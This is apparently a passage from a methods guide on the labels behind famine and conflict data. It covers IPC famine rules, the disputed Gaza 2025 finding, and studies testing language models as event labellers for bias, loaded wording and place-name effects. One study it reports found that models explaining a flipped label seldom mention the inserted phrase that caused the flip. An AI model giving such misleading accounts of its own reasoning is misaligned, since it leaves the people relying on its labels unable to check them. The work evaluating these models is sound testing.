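| 4, emergency | Has large gaps in its food, or avoids them only by emergency measures |
| 5, catastrophe | Has an extreme lack of food after trying every way of coping |

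An area normally gets the most severe phase that at least 20 per cent of its people have reached. If 10 per cent are in Phase 4 and 49 per cent in Phase 3, the area is in Phase 3.

Famine, which is Phase 5 for a whole area, has a stricter rule. The fact sheet by the IPC (2024) gives three criteria:

- At least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished.
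- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease. (For children under five, the figure is four in every 10,000.)

In a district of 100,000 people, the last criterion means 20 deaths a day. Because an area must meet all three criteria, thousands of its households can be in catastrophe without the area officially being in famine.

To classify a famine "with solid evidence", the IPC needs clear evidence on all three criteria. For "famine with reasonable evidence", it needs clear evidence on two and must reasonably judge from the wider evidence that the area has probably met the third. The IPC called this second category "Famine Likely" until 2022, so a program that searches old reports for the current phrase will miss South Sudan in 2020.

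When a working group finds a famine or can't agree whether there is one, the IPC turns to its Famine Review Committee, a small panel of independent experts on food, nutrition and mortality. IPC staff or a partner organisation can also request a review. The committee examines the working group's evidence, without collecting data of its own, and decides whether a famine classification is plausible. This typically takes two to three weeks, according to FEWS NET (2024), a famine-warning service funded by the US government. The IPC leaves any formal declaration of famine to governments and UN agencies.

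The committee's reports contain several kinds of finding that a careless coder could record as "famine". The labels below suit a model whose target is famine occurring now.

| Finding | Meaning | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Famine, solid evidence | Clear evidence on all three criteria | Yes |
| Famine, reasonable evidence | Clear evidence on two, the third inferred | Yes, with the grade recorded |
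| Famine projected | Analysts think famine is the most likely outcome later | A forecast, not an outcome |
| Risk of famine | Famine could happen if conditions get worse than expected | A forecast, not an outcome |
| Not classified | Too little evidence | Unknown |

A table by the World Peace Foundation (2025) lists six findings about places in South Sudan between 2016 and 2020. Only two, in 2017 and 2020, were findings of famine.

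Confirmed famines are very rare. *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* (Welsh, Alterman and Virzi, 2025) reports that Gaza's was only the fifth since the IPC began, far fewer than the 36 genocides and politicides in Harff's data. Most statistical models therefore predict Phase 3 or above, which is common enough to learn from. Advertising such a model as a famine predictor hides this change of target.

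### Gaza in August 2025

The committee's most disputed decision concerns the Gaza Strip in the summer of 2025, after months of war and tight restrictions on supplies. Analysts met from 30 July to 4 August, and the committee published its conclusions on 22 August in the IPC's *Famine Review Committee* (2025). The conclusions differed between Gaza's governorates, or districts.

| Governorate | Households in Phase 5 | Children malnourished, by arm measurement | Conclusion to 15 August | Projection to 30 September |
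| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaza (includes Gaza City) | 30% | Above 15% | Famine, reasonable evidence | Famine |
| Deir al-Balah | 25% | 9% | Emergency | Famine |
| Khan Younis | 20% | Below 15% | Emergency | Famine |
| North Gaza | 40% | Too little data | Not classified | Not classified |

Nobody analysed Rafah, which was largely empty. The committee thought conditions in North Gaza were as bad as in Gaza Governorate or worse, but recommended no classification because it knew too little about the people still there.

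#### Two ways to measure a malnourished child

Fieldworkers can measure acute malnutrition by comparing a child's weight with that of healthy children of the same height. The IPC prefers this measure, and the 30 per cent criterion refers to it. Fieldworkers can also measure around the child's upper arm with a tape, and count the child as malnourished if the arm measures less than 12.5 centimetres. This is much easier to do in a war but usually identifies fewer children as malnourished, so the IPC uses a lower cut-off of 15 per cent for arm measurements.

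An acute malnutrition rate above 15 per cent, based on arm circumference, can mean either Phase 4 or Phase 5 on the IPC's malnutrition scale. Analysts have to use other evidence to decide which phase applies, including how arm circumference and weight-for-height are related locally.

No one had surveyed a representative sample of children in Gaza during the war. The committee had only arm measurements from clinics, vaccination campaigns and feeding programmes. To relate the two measures, it used nine surveys from elsewhere in the Middle East, in which the median malnutrition rate by weight for height was 1.9 times the median rate by arm measurement. An arm-based rate of 15 per cent would therefore correspond to 28.5 per cent by weight for height, which is close to 30.

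In Gaza Governorate the malnutrition rate, measured by arm circumference, had passed 15 per cent and was doubling about every four weeks. In a July telephone survey, 36 per cent of respondents there reported very severe hunger. The committee had no direct evidence on deaths from malnutrition in the period, so it inferred that they had passed the threshold and therefore graded the evidence "reasonable".

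#### Objections to the rule

Israel published its objections in September 2025. In *Politics Disguised as Science*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli defence body that controls the entry of goods to Gaza, calculate from the same regional data that the ratio is about 1.3, not 1.9. With that ratio, the cut-off by arm measurement should be 30 ÷ 1.3, or about 23 per cent.

Some of the disagreement may come from the method of averaging. Suppose three surveys find rates of 4, 8 and 10 per cent by weight for height and 5, 4 and 8 per cent by arm circumference. The medians are 8 and 5, which gives a ratio of 1.6. But the ratios for each survey are 0.8, 2 and 1.25, and their median is 1.25. The committee later acknowledged that several methods exist and that their results vary somewhat.

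Some critics also said that the IPC had quietly lowered its threshold for Gaza. The IPC replied, in a statement quoted by The JC, that it was applying established standards and that its fact sheet omits the arm measure because the sheet covers only the basics. Israel National News reports that the IPC also cited its use of the measure in South Sudan and Sudan. Alex de Waal, director of the World Peace Foundation, told the BBC that the thresholds had not changed.

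These replies answer the charge that the IPC invented a rule for Gaza, but they don't show whether 15 or 23 per cent was the right cut-off there, because nobody had measured the same Gazan children both ways.

#### Objections to the data

Israel's most specific complaint about the data concerns the children's measurements. The full July data, on more than 15,700 children, gave a malnutrition rate of 12.2 per cent, below even the lower cut-off. The annex to the committee's report covered only about half of these children. By Israel's account, the IPC admitted on 30 August that the committee had used another, larger data set, received on 12 August, which its report had not disclosed. Israel says that this data set includes samples the IPC should have rejected, and that someone moved the dates of the largest sample in a way that exaggerated the rise.

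The committee answered in December in the IPC's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025). It wrote that aid agencies add records to the database almost daily, so copies taken on different dates differ slightly. The agencies also normally publish monthly figures, but the committee had asked for half-month figures because conditions were changing fast.

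Whether 12.2 per cent contradicts the finding depends on the trend. If the rate was doubling every four weeks and fieldworkers measured similar numbers of children throughout July, an average of 12.2 per cent implies about 17 per cent by the end of the month. If the rate was flat, as Israel says the annex indicates, it was still about 12 per cent at the end of July. Publishing the wrong table was therefore a serious fault, because it kept readers from checking the trend on which the finding partly depended.

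Israel also says that measurements from hospitals and feeding programmes can't represent the whole population. The committee accepts that parents of thin children may be more likely to bring them for screening, which would raise the measured rate of malnutrition. But on balance it thinks the data understate malnutrition, because many of the screened children were receiving extra food and many screenings left out children already under treatment.

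The evidence on hunger was also mixed. Israel points out that a second July survey found 12 per cent of households in the worst category, against 36 per cent in the survey the committee mainly relied on. The famine criterion is 20 per cent, so the choice of survey affected whether it was met. The committee's recommendations in August included checking that organisations used consistent Arabic translations of the hunger questions.

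Deaths are the weakest part of the evidence. Israel calculates that a famine by the IPC's standard, even in Gaza City alone, would have caused 100 to 200 deaths from malnutrition a day. In mid-August, Gaza's health ministry was reporting about six a day across the whole Strip and had recorded 240 in total. The committee replied that the ministry mostly counts people who die in hospital or whose bodies reach one, and leaves out deaths in which hunger was only a contributing cause. Both points are sound, since the criterion includes deaths from disease combined with malnutrition, but they don't show that the true number reached the threshold. A data set should record the mortality criterion for Gaza as "inferred".

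#### Objections to the forecast

The projection that famine would spread to Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis assumed that recent trends would continue. In Deir al-Balah, a rate of 9 per cent that doubles every six weeks would reach about 25 per cent by the end of September. Israel objects that food prices were already falling sharply and more aid was arriving, and that the deaths implied by the IPC's warning of March 2024 had never occurred.

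The committee wrote in August that better access to food might keep the two governorates below the thresholds. In December it said that a projection should count as "effective, rather than inaccurate" if it prompts action that prevents the outcome. That reasonably describes the purpose of warnings, but it makes them very hard to score, because when the outcome doesn't occur, it can be impossible to tell whether the warning prevented it or the forecast was wrong.

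#### Where the dispute stands

The committee has not withdrawn its finding. In December 2025 it reviewed the data available at the time of the August analysis and repeated that famine conditions had existed in Gaza Governorate from July to mid-August. It also confirmed the 15 per cent cut-off, noting that it had used this cut-off in all five of its Gaza reviews but had put malnutrition in Phase 5 only once. *Updated Gaza data shows famine claims likely inflated by UN-backed monitor* (2025), an article reposted by Human Rights Voices, argues that aid agencies' later figures undercut the finding. The December review doesn't fully answer this argument because it didn't consider later data.

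A ceasefire began in October 2025 and supplies increased. In December the IPC said that Gaza was no longer in famine (Common Dreams, 2026), although more than 100,000 people had still been in Phase 5 in October and November (TRT World). The IPC's *Gaza Strip* (2026) put the whole territory in Phase 3 in July, with 59 per cent of people in crisis or worse and a projected 67 per cent by December. On 30 November the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, told the Security Council that the gains were fading as aid money ran short (Elia, 2026, *La ONU alerta*). Israel rejects the 2026 analysis too, and COGAT complained that the IPC ignored official Israeli data (Halabi, 2026, *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*).

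In June 2026 fieldworkers finally carried out a standard child nutrition survey in Gaza and found acute malnutrition below 5 per cent. Such surveys usually measure weight, height and arm circumference, so the results could help settle the ratio, although the estimate will be imprecise at such low rates.

A label can change by accident when sources describe the same classification differently. AP's *Famine has ended in Gaza* (2026) is accurate, but de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey write in *Rethinking current famine classification* that the declaration "was retracted" in December 2025. A coder who believed this would wrongly change the entry for August 2025 to "no". The correct record is famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate from 1 July to 15 August 2025, with Israel's objection noted, and no famine classification there from October 2025.

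### Past famines that would miss the threshold

De Zwarte and her colleagues instead argue that the rule recognises famine too late or not at all. During the Dutch Hunger Winter of 1944–45, when German occupation forces restricted food supplies, infant deaths in the big cities reached about 3.4 per 10,000 infants a day in March 1945. Deaths among children aged one to four rose sevenfold, but only to 0.5 per 10,000 a day. Both rates are below the IPC's threshold of four for children under five, although historians have no doubt that this was a famine.

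The IPC's designers had rural Africa in mind, where death rates are normally higher than in Gaza. De Zwarte and colleagues calculate that deaths not caused by injury would have to rise more than twentyfold in Gaza to reach the famine threshold of two per 10,000 people a day, but only six- or sevenfold in rural Somalia or South Sudan.

A threshold based on the relative rise in mortality would remove this difference, but a country with very low normal mortality could then be classified as in famine even though its death rate was lower than that of a poor country that was not. Whether the relative rise or the absolute death rate matters more is partly a value judgement.

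Death rates also rise late. In the western Netherlands, rations fell below subsistence about three months before deaths increased. One proposal is to monitor newborn babies' weight, which fell by 300 grams on average among those whose mothers went hungry in the last three months of pregnancy. A forecaster could use birth weight as an input wherever hospitals still record it. But giving famines from history books the same label as IPC famines would train the model on two definitions.

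### Caution just below the line

Famine findings are a tiny part of the IPC's work. Most classifications are about whether an area is in Phase 2 or Phase 3, where the IPC says people need urgent help. According to the University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*, the IPC asked outside researchers in 2021 to evaluate its system, and they found that it underestimates food insecurity. Donors often suspect analysts of exaggerating to attract money.

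*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz, Michelson, Baylis and Kim) examined nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. An area enters Phase 3 when at least 20 per cent of its people are in crisis or worse. If analysts reported what they found, the number of areas should change smoothly across that line. Analysts usually round to the nearest 5 per cent, so 15 per cent is usually the highest figure below the line. Based on a smooth curve fitted to the distribution, there were 46 per cent more areas than expected at 15 per cent, 15 per cent fewer at 25 per cent and 19 per cent fewer at 30 per cent.

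For 1,849 of the assessments, from 15 countries, the researchers also had the survey indicators that the analysts had used, such as how varied people's diets were and whether they skipped meals. Each indicator gives an estimate of the share of people in crisis. Averaging the indicators gave 293 million people in crisis or worse, while the IPC's analysts had counted 227 million, about a fifth fewer. Only about 6.5 per cent of the shortfall came from areas near the 20 per cent threshold, so most of it can't be due to analysts keeping areas just under that threshold.

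The gap was larger where the indicators disagreed. Baylis said in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that the analysts worry about being accused of overestimating, "so, when in doubt, they undercount".

Analysts may, however, have good reasons to depart from the average of the indicators. They may know that an indicator is misleading in their country, or may allow for food aid that is about to arrive. The researchers tested the first possibility by leaving out one indicator at a time, which didn't change the result. They could test the second only in Afghanistan, where they couldn't rule it out. The bunching at 15 per cent is harder to explain in these ways, because local knowledge should not depend on an administrative threshold. These findings don't show whether analysts are cautious about famine, since the sample contained only one Phase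 5 area and the researchers found no undercounting at Phase 4 and above.

### What a model learns from the phases

Suppose that h is the percentage of people in an area who are really in crisis, and that analysts subtract an amount c, which grows with d, the disagreement between indicators. The label is then

y = 1 if h − c(d) ≥ 20, and otherwise 0

A model trained on y estimates the chance that analysts will classify an area as in crisis, which is lower than the chance that h has reached 20. The difference is greatest where indicators conflict. Suppose 23 per cent of people are in crisis in every district of a country. Analysts record 22 per cent and Phase 3 in farming districts, where the indicators agree, but 17 per cent and Phase 2 in herding districts, where they conflict. The model will then forecast no crisis in herding districts, although the share of people in crisis is the same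 there. As with the hospital program, testing the model against the analysts' classifications won't expose the error.

In *Predicting food crises using news streams* (2023), Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger used deep learning to extract warning signs of food crises from 11.2 million news articles. They added these to conventional inputs to predict food insecurity in districts of 21 countries, using FEWS NET's phases on the IPC scale as labels. Between 2009 and 2020, the news indicators substantially improved predictions up to 12 months ahead, compared with models that used no text.

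That result is useful to an agency that wants to know where the next official crisis will be. But FEWS NET's analysts also read the news, so articles could help to predict their judgements without helping to predict hunger itself. A builder could test this by checking the system against household surveys that the analysts hadn't seen.

Food aid also complicates the label. The 2026 projection for Gaza put 67 per cent of people in crisis or worse with the aid that the IPC expected, and 90 per cent without it. A model trained on figures that include the effect of aid predicts hunger after aid. An agency that uses such a model to decide where aid is no longer needed may withdraw it from places where it is working.

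### Governments that block or leave the classification

De Zwarte and her colleagues warn that a strict rule with three criteria gives governments a reason to restrict data, because a famine that nobody can measure may never become official. North Gaza had the highest share of households in Phase 5 but received no classification. De Waal told the BBC that Israel prevents the collection of humanitarian data and then complains about its quality. Aid agencies planned a representative survey during the ceasefire of early 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out.

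In December 2024, as the committee was about to report that famine had spread in Sudan, the country's government suspended its participation in the IPC and accused it of publishing unreliable reports. The committee still published its findings, which identified famine in five areas and projected it in five more, according to Concern Worldwide. In November 2025 the committee found famine in the cities of El Fasher and Kadugli. The suspension didn't prevent these findings, but it removed national officials from the discussion and can make surveys harder to arrange.

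The gaps can bias the estimated rate because they are most likely where hunger is worst. Suppose a country has 100 districts. Analysts classify ten as Phase 4 or above and 80 as less severe, and they cannot enter the other ten. Coding the closed districts as "no" gives a rate of 10 per cent. Dropping them gives 10 out of 90, or 11 per cent, but assumes that closed districts are like open ones. If all ten closed districts are as bad as North Gaza, the true rate is 20 per cent. It is more honest to report the range from 10 to 20 per cent and to fit the model twice, once with the closed districts coded "no" and once with them coded "yes".

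### FEWS NET and the shrinking record

The US government set up FEWS NET in 1985, after famine in Ethiopia. Its analysts use the IPC's scale but can classify a country without the agreement of a national working group. This makes FEWS NET a useful check when a government interferes, though it depends on US government funding.

The Famine Review Committee did not accept FEWS NET's May 2024 analysis of northern Gaza, as World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2024) notes. In December FEWS NET published another warning of famine there. The US ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, criticised it for using outdated population figures. He may have been right, but FEWS NET took the report down because the US aid agency asked it to. The two cases need different entries in a data set, because experts rejected the May analysis after a technical review, while the request to withdraw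 the December report came from the government that funded it.

FEWS NET then went offline in January 2025, when the Trump administration paused foreign aid, and stayed offline through June. Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) describes the effect on the World Food Security Outlook, the World Bank's quarterly model-based estimates of hunger, which combine economic forecasts, development statistics and monitoring of acute hunger. FEWS NET normally supplies three rounds of assessments a year, but the Bank had only one for its preliminary estimate of 2025.

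Other sources of data were shrinking too. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, interviewed 800,000 households in 2025, down from 1.1 million in 2024. In March 2026, only two of 18 countries in West and Central Africa had newly collected data to support their regional assessment. The 2026 edition of the Global Report on Food Crises had no usable figures for 18 of the 65 countries and territories it selected. About 44 million people in crisis-affected areas live in countries without usable data, out of 335 million in the full sample. That is about one in eight, though Farming Portal reports it as nearly one in three.

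When surveys stop in a country, a model can still produce an estimate for it from older patterns and from places that still have data. Unless the builder widens the stated uncertainty, users can't see that the estimate is now based on much less data. If unsurveyed countries also drop out of the published totals, world hunger may appear to fall.

### Checks before using an official label

1. Read the technical manual as well as the fact sheet. The fact sheet gives 30 per cent for child malnutrition and doesn't mention the arm measure that decided the Gaza case.
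2. Store the measurements behind each classification, the cut-off applied and the grade of evidence. Anyone who prefers 23 per cent to 15 can then relabel the cases and see whether the forecasts change.
3. Record the period a classification describes separately from its publication date. The finding for Gaza covers 1 July onwards, but nobody could have used it in a forecast before 22 August.
4. Where the underlying indicators are available, fit a second model to them and compare the two. Districts that the second model rates as much hungrier are the first places to look for analysts' caution.
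5. Count the unclassified areas by country and year, and find out why each is missing. A sudden increase may mean that a government closed an area or that a donor stopped paying, and neither is evidence that people there have enough to eat.
6. Look for a source that doesn't depend on the same government, funder or survey, since sources that share data will tend to agree, as the coup lists do.

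## Using language models to label events

No official body classifies most violent events the way the IPC classifies hunger, so someone has to read the reports. There are too many for a small team. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, counted about 1.1 million English-language news articles on conflict in Ukraine between January 2020 and February 2026. At two minutes an article, one person working full time would need about 18 years to read them.

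Programs have helped label events since the 1990s, but the early ones looked up verbs and names in dictionaries that researchers had to compile by hand. Researchers can instead give a language model a report and a list of permitted labels, ask it to choose one, and repeat this cheaply for thousands of reports.

Using a language model to label events is riskiest when the label is contested. A team of human coders usually includes people with different biases, so their errors partly cancel out. A single model applies the same bias to every report, such as a tendency to classify people killed by soldiers as fighters. A forecaster trained on the model's labels will learn that bias, just as one trained on the IPC's famine classifications would learn its analysts' caution.

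### Six models and 2,000 events

*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested six models on 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, all taken from ACLED's records for 2020 to 2024. Half of the events involved state forces. Each model read ACLED's short description of each event and chose one of ACLED's six categories: battles, violence against civilians, explosions and remote violence, protests, riots, or strategic developments (such as arrests and troop movements).

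Four of the models were general-purpose ones that anyone can download. Muki and Owolabi made the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, by training existing models on 81,104 African events from ACLED. The last two columns of the table show how often each model confused battles with violence against civilians in Cameroon.

| Model | Accuracy, Nigeria | Accuracy, Cameroon | Battles labelled as violence against civilians | Violence against civilians labelled as battles |
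| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4% | 61.8% | 62 of 339 | 0 of 362 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5% | 68.8% | 35 of 339 | 0 of 362 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | 69.9% | 16 of 339 | 6 of 362 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.0% | 66.2% | 14 of 339 | 6 of 362 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2% | 94.3% | 2 of 339 | 1 of 362 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0% | 96.4% | 1 of 339 | 3 of 362 |

Gemma mislabelled 62 of the battles in the Cameroon sample (18.29 per cent) as violence against civilians, and never mislabelled violence against civilians as a battle. Unless other errors offset these, they would raise the number of recorded attacks on civilians in the sample by about a sixth.

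Muki and Owolabi call this error "false illegitimation" because they treat battles as legitimate violence. That reads too much into ACLED's category, which records that armed groups fought each other, not whether either side committed war crimes. Some of the errors may have arisen simply because the prompt named the six categories without defining them, which left Gemma without a rule for distinguishing battles from attacks on civilians.

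Adding labelled examples to the prompt did not reliably reduce the models' errors. With three examples of each category, Gemma's errors fell from 62 to 22, but with five they rose to 34. OLMo's errors fell from 14 to 11 with three examples and rose to 38 with five.

### The gap between soldiers and other armed groups

All six models used the label "violence against civilians" less often when state forces were involved. In Nigeria the gap ranged from 18 to 36 percentage points among the untrained models and was still about 31 points for the two trained models. Muki and Owolabi conclude that training on ACLED does not remove a bias in favour of the state.

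The gap doesn't account for what actually happened, though, and Nigeria's jihadist groups may simply attack civilians more often than its army does. At least 25 points of the model's 30.7-point gap must come from ACLED's own labels. AfroConfliBERT disagreed with ACLED on only 28 of the 1,000 Nigerian events. With 500 events in each group, changing one label moves the gap by at most 0.2 points, so those 28 disagreements can explain at most 5.6 points.

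A fairer comparison uses only the events that ACLED labels as violence against civilians and measures how often each model recognised them. In Nigeria, Mistral's recognition rate was 22.5 percentage points lower when the perpetrators were state forces, a serious fault in a program meant to monitor abuses. The difference was 6.6 points for AfroConfliLLAMA and 4.0 for AfroConfliBERT, though the AfroConfliBERT difference could be due to chance. Some bias therefore probably survived the training, but far less than 31 points.

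The test can't show whether ACLED's own 25-point gap reflects how soldiers behave or how people report on them. Muki and Owolabi give the example of an event in which police killed a "suspected" Boko Haram fighter, which ACLED labeled a "battle". If the man was actually a farmer, the label is wrong, but a model that repeats it is still scored as correct.

### Phrases that change the label

Muki and Owolabi also edited the descriptions to see whether loaded wording would change a label. They report that inserting "violating human rights" changed it in 66.7 per cent of cases in Cameroon. That figure is based on only six insertions, four of which changed the label, and apparently came from trying one description on each of the six models. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 96 per cent.

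The Nigerian results are more reliable. Inserting "unprovoked" changed 21.1 per cent of labels and inserting "using excessive force" changed 19.3 per cent. Each phrase was inserted 114 times. Harmless edits, such as replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday", changed 4.4 per cent. In Cameroon the same two phrases changed labels only slightly more often than the harmless edits did. The trained models were much steadier than OLMo, which changed 34.2 per cent of its labels in Nigeria when Muki and Owolabi added condemning phrases.

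Some of these label flips are defensible. "Unprovoked" suggests that the victims weren't fighting, which is relevant to whether the event was a battle, whereas "brutally" adds a judgement and hardly any information. But a government or rebel group can put either word in its press releases, and a program that collects reports automatically will include those releases.

Asking a model to explain its label is a poor safeguard. When an inserted phrase changed the label, only 8 to 18 per cent of the four untrained models' explanations mentioned the phrase. Most gave another reason that sounded sensible.

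### Larger models and the names of places

Muki and Owolabi's untrained models have between three and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), few enough to run on a good laptop, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the best models of late 2026. The underlying problem may remain, though, because larger models also contain more information about each place, which can interfere with how they interpret the evidence.

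In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed this with satellite images instead of conflict reports. They asked 27 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, whether an image showed damaged buildings. Some requests included a sentence that named the place but mentioned no disaster. On images taken before a disaster, when every building was intact, the models wrongly reported damage 7.4 per cent of the time without the place name and 12.6 per cent with it. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate rose by 12.1 percentage points, more than the average.

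Place names could also make models miss damage. When Chen and colleagues labelled images of real destruction with the name of a place not known for disasters, the models' detection rate fell from 68.5 to 54.5 per cent. Even without a name, the models inferred where an image came from and reported more damage if they inferred a country affected by conflict. If text coding works the same way, models will report massacres more readily in places associated with them, but this is a conjecture, since judging a photograph differs from deciding whether a report describes a battle.

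### Swapping the countries

The most direct way to test a model for favouritism is to swap the parties and keep the other facts the same. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) did this with 5,600 pairs of prompts and seven downloadable models, the largest with 397 billion parameters. In one pair, the first prompt describes Russia's armed forces bombing an apartment building and killing 106 Ukrainian civilians, and the second swaps the two countries. The models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue for the victim's side.

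Another language model then scored how unevenly each pair of answers treated the two countries, on a scale from 0 to 15. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than they treated invented countries or pairs such as France and Germany. The difference ranged from 0.50 to 2.11 points. Three of the models were least even on legal classification, one of the four tasks.

To help interpret these scores, Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening line of some prompts and kept the countries in place. For countries in conflict or tension, the answers still differed by 2.54 points on average, compared with 3.78 when the countries were swapped. About two-thirds of the unevenness was therefore ordinary inconsistency. The score covers an answer's tone and depth as well as its conclusion, so it isn't the share of legal labels that changed.

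Sometimes the legal analysis did change. In one scenario, an army abducts about 3,500 children and forces them to fight. Mistral-Small-3.2 discussed whether the acts could be genocide when the army was Azerbaijan's and the children were Armenian, but not when the roles were reversed. Someone using these answers to label events as possible genocide would have labeled the same acts differently depending on which side committed them.

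Some differences between a model's answers when the countries are swapped have reasons other than favouritism. Output from one of the Qwen models, which come from China, included the reasonable objection that Yemen's forces lack the means to drop the 2,000-pound bomb in the scenario, but no such objection about Saudi Arabia. Swapping the countries is a fair test only if the scenario is about equally believable either way.

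### The language of the question

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, took airstrikes from UCDP's data and asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, how many people each had killed. They asked about Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic, and about Turkish strikes in Turkish and Kurdish. In the attacker's language, the model's estimates were 34 per cent lower (give or take 11) than in the language of the people attacked, and it was more likely to deny that the strike had happened. A simpler check on GPT-4 showed the same trend.

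A gap that size can determine whether an event enters a data set. If the model estimates a year's deaths at 30 in Arabic, its estimate in Hebrew would be about 20, below UCDP's threshold of 25.

The estimates were wrong in both languages. They were well above the tolls in Arabic news reports, and Steinert and Kazenwadel suspect that the model was confusing each strike with deadlier, more famous ones. These models are old and were answering from memory. A labeller that is given the report has less need to guess, so builders should tell it to use only the report and to answer "not stated" when a fact is missing. They still need to test it in each language their reports use.

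### Putting the definition in the prompt

If a model may be using the wrong sense of a word, the obvious remedy is to define the word for it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.2 3B classified thousands of incident descriptions, once with only the category names and once with a short definition of each category. Two American monitoring groups, AMCHA and the ADL, had already labelled the descriptions.

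Definitions helped GPT-4o most where a category had a technical meaning. They raised its average F1 score on AMCHA's categories of hostile speech from 56 to 67 per cent. (F1 is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.) One of these categories, "genocidal expression", can include a painted swastika in AMCHA's usage, and GPT-4o's score on it rose from 57 to 74 per cent when the prompt included this explanation. For physical acts such as vandalism, definitions did not improve its scores, and labelled examples worked better.

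Adding definitions also made some results worse. GPT-4o labelled 90.8 per cent of the ADL's incidents as antisemitic when given definitions, down from 97.6 per cent without them. Llama's false alarm rate rose from 1.6 to 13.4 per cent, as it began labelling harmless events such as a Passover meal or a folk-dance class as antisemitic. Builders therefore need to measure a definition's effect after adding it.

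A labeling prompt needs the complete definition, including rules for incidents that fit more than one category. AMCHA sorts incidents into "expression" and "targeting", and puts those that are both under "targeting" only. GPT-4o's labeling of swastika graffiti as "expression" counted as a mistake, but the prompt hadn't included that rule. The prompt also defined "expression" partly by referring to the US State Department's definition of antisemitism without quoting it, so the model had to rely on what it remembered. Similarly, a prompt for labeling genocide is better if it quotes the 1948 Convention's definition instead of only citing it, and better still if it adds a rule for inferring intent.

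Halevy and colleagues deliberately left out the most disputed cases, which were incidents whose only labels concerned hostility to Israel, because the leading definitions of antisemitism disagree about them. Their results show that a model can learn someone's usage from a definition in fairly clear cases. They did not test whether the model would keep to that usage in politically charged cases.

Performance was much worse on real newspaper articles than in the earlier tests, which used tidy summaries of a sentence or two. Human experts found 19 antisemitic incidents in 224 campus news articles. GPT-4o, given definitions, found 10 of them and raised 27 false alarms. The ACLED descriptions that Muki and Owolabi used were much like the tidy summaries, so a system that labels raw news will probably be less accurate than the results from either set suggest.

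### Wars that get little coverage

Giving a model a definition doesn't give it facts it never learned. Nemkova compared English-language coverage of 22 countries and found 0.29 articles for each violent event or protest in Myanmar and 63.9 for each one in Israel. She then gave two models only a country's name and a one-month period, and asked them whether deaths there would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level.

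Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases from the four most-covered countries and missed the five real escalations. A logistic regression that used recent violence but not the country's identity did better overall than either model. Giving the models recent event counts made their overall results worse.

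Nemkova tested forecasts rather than labels, used models that are now old, and can't prove that thin coverage was the cause. But the same weakness would matter for labelling. To tell a battle from a massacre in a short report from eastern Congo, a coder often has to know whether a group with an unfamiliar name is a militia or a farmers' association. Builders can supply some of this knowledge, for example with a dated list of each country's armed groups. They should also report accuracy separately for little-covered countries, because a good average can hide failure where the forecaster has the fewest other sources.

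### Testing a labeller

Together these studies suggest a test that a builder can run before labelling a whole archive:

1. Write out the full definition, with rules for borderline cases and an option for "not enough information". One party's denial shouldn't be enough to make a case "disputed", since that would create false balance.
2. Label a sample of a few hundred reports, then make a harmless change to each, such as a different weekday, and label them again. The number of changed labels is the noise level.
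3. Swap the attackers and the victims, and nothing else. Skip any label that depends on who acted. A general who removes a president has carried out a coup, but a president who removes a general has not.
4. Add and remove loaded words such as "brutally" and "terrorist".
5. Translate the reports into the languages of both sides, and have a speaker check that the meaning survived.
6. Count the flips of each kind, and record their direction.
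7. Have people with different political views label the same reports independently, using the same definition.

Suppose a builder in Kestria, the invented country with a rebellion, has 200 reports like this one: soldiers entered a village and shot 12 men; the army says the men opened fire first, and their relatives say they were unarmed farmers. The model must choose between "battle" and "violence against civilians". Here are its flips:

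| Change made to every report | Labels changed, out of 200 | Excess over the harmless change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different weekday | 8 | – |
| Soldiers and rebels trade places | 30 | 22 |
| "Brutally" added | 24 | 16 |
| Translation into the minority's language | 14 | 6 |

As a rough check, an excess is probably real if it is more than twice the square root of the sum of the two counts. For the swap, the excess is 22 and the threshold is 2 × √(30 + 8), or about 12. The excess for the adjective also passes (16 against a threshold of 11), but the one for the translation doesn't (6 against 9), so the builder would need more reports to tell whether language matters.

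This fault would bias the data against rebels. Of the 30 labels that changed in the swap, 26 went from "battle" to "violence against civilians" when rebels became the attackers, and four went the other way. If the model had labeled 80 of the original reports as violence against civilians, it would label 102 that way after the swap, about a quarter more for the same acts.

The builder then recruits two groups of coders, one broadly sympathetic to the government and one to the minority. They agree on 160 reports and disagree on 40. The model matches both groups on 152 of the 160. On the 40 disputed reports, it matches the government's sympathisers 32 times and the minority's eight times. Its agreement with the first group is (152 + 32) / 200, or 92 per cent, and with the second (152 + 8) / 200, or 80 per cent.

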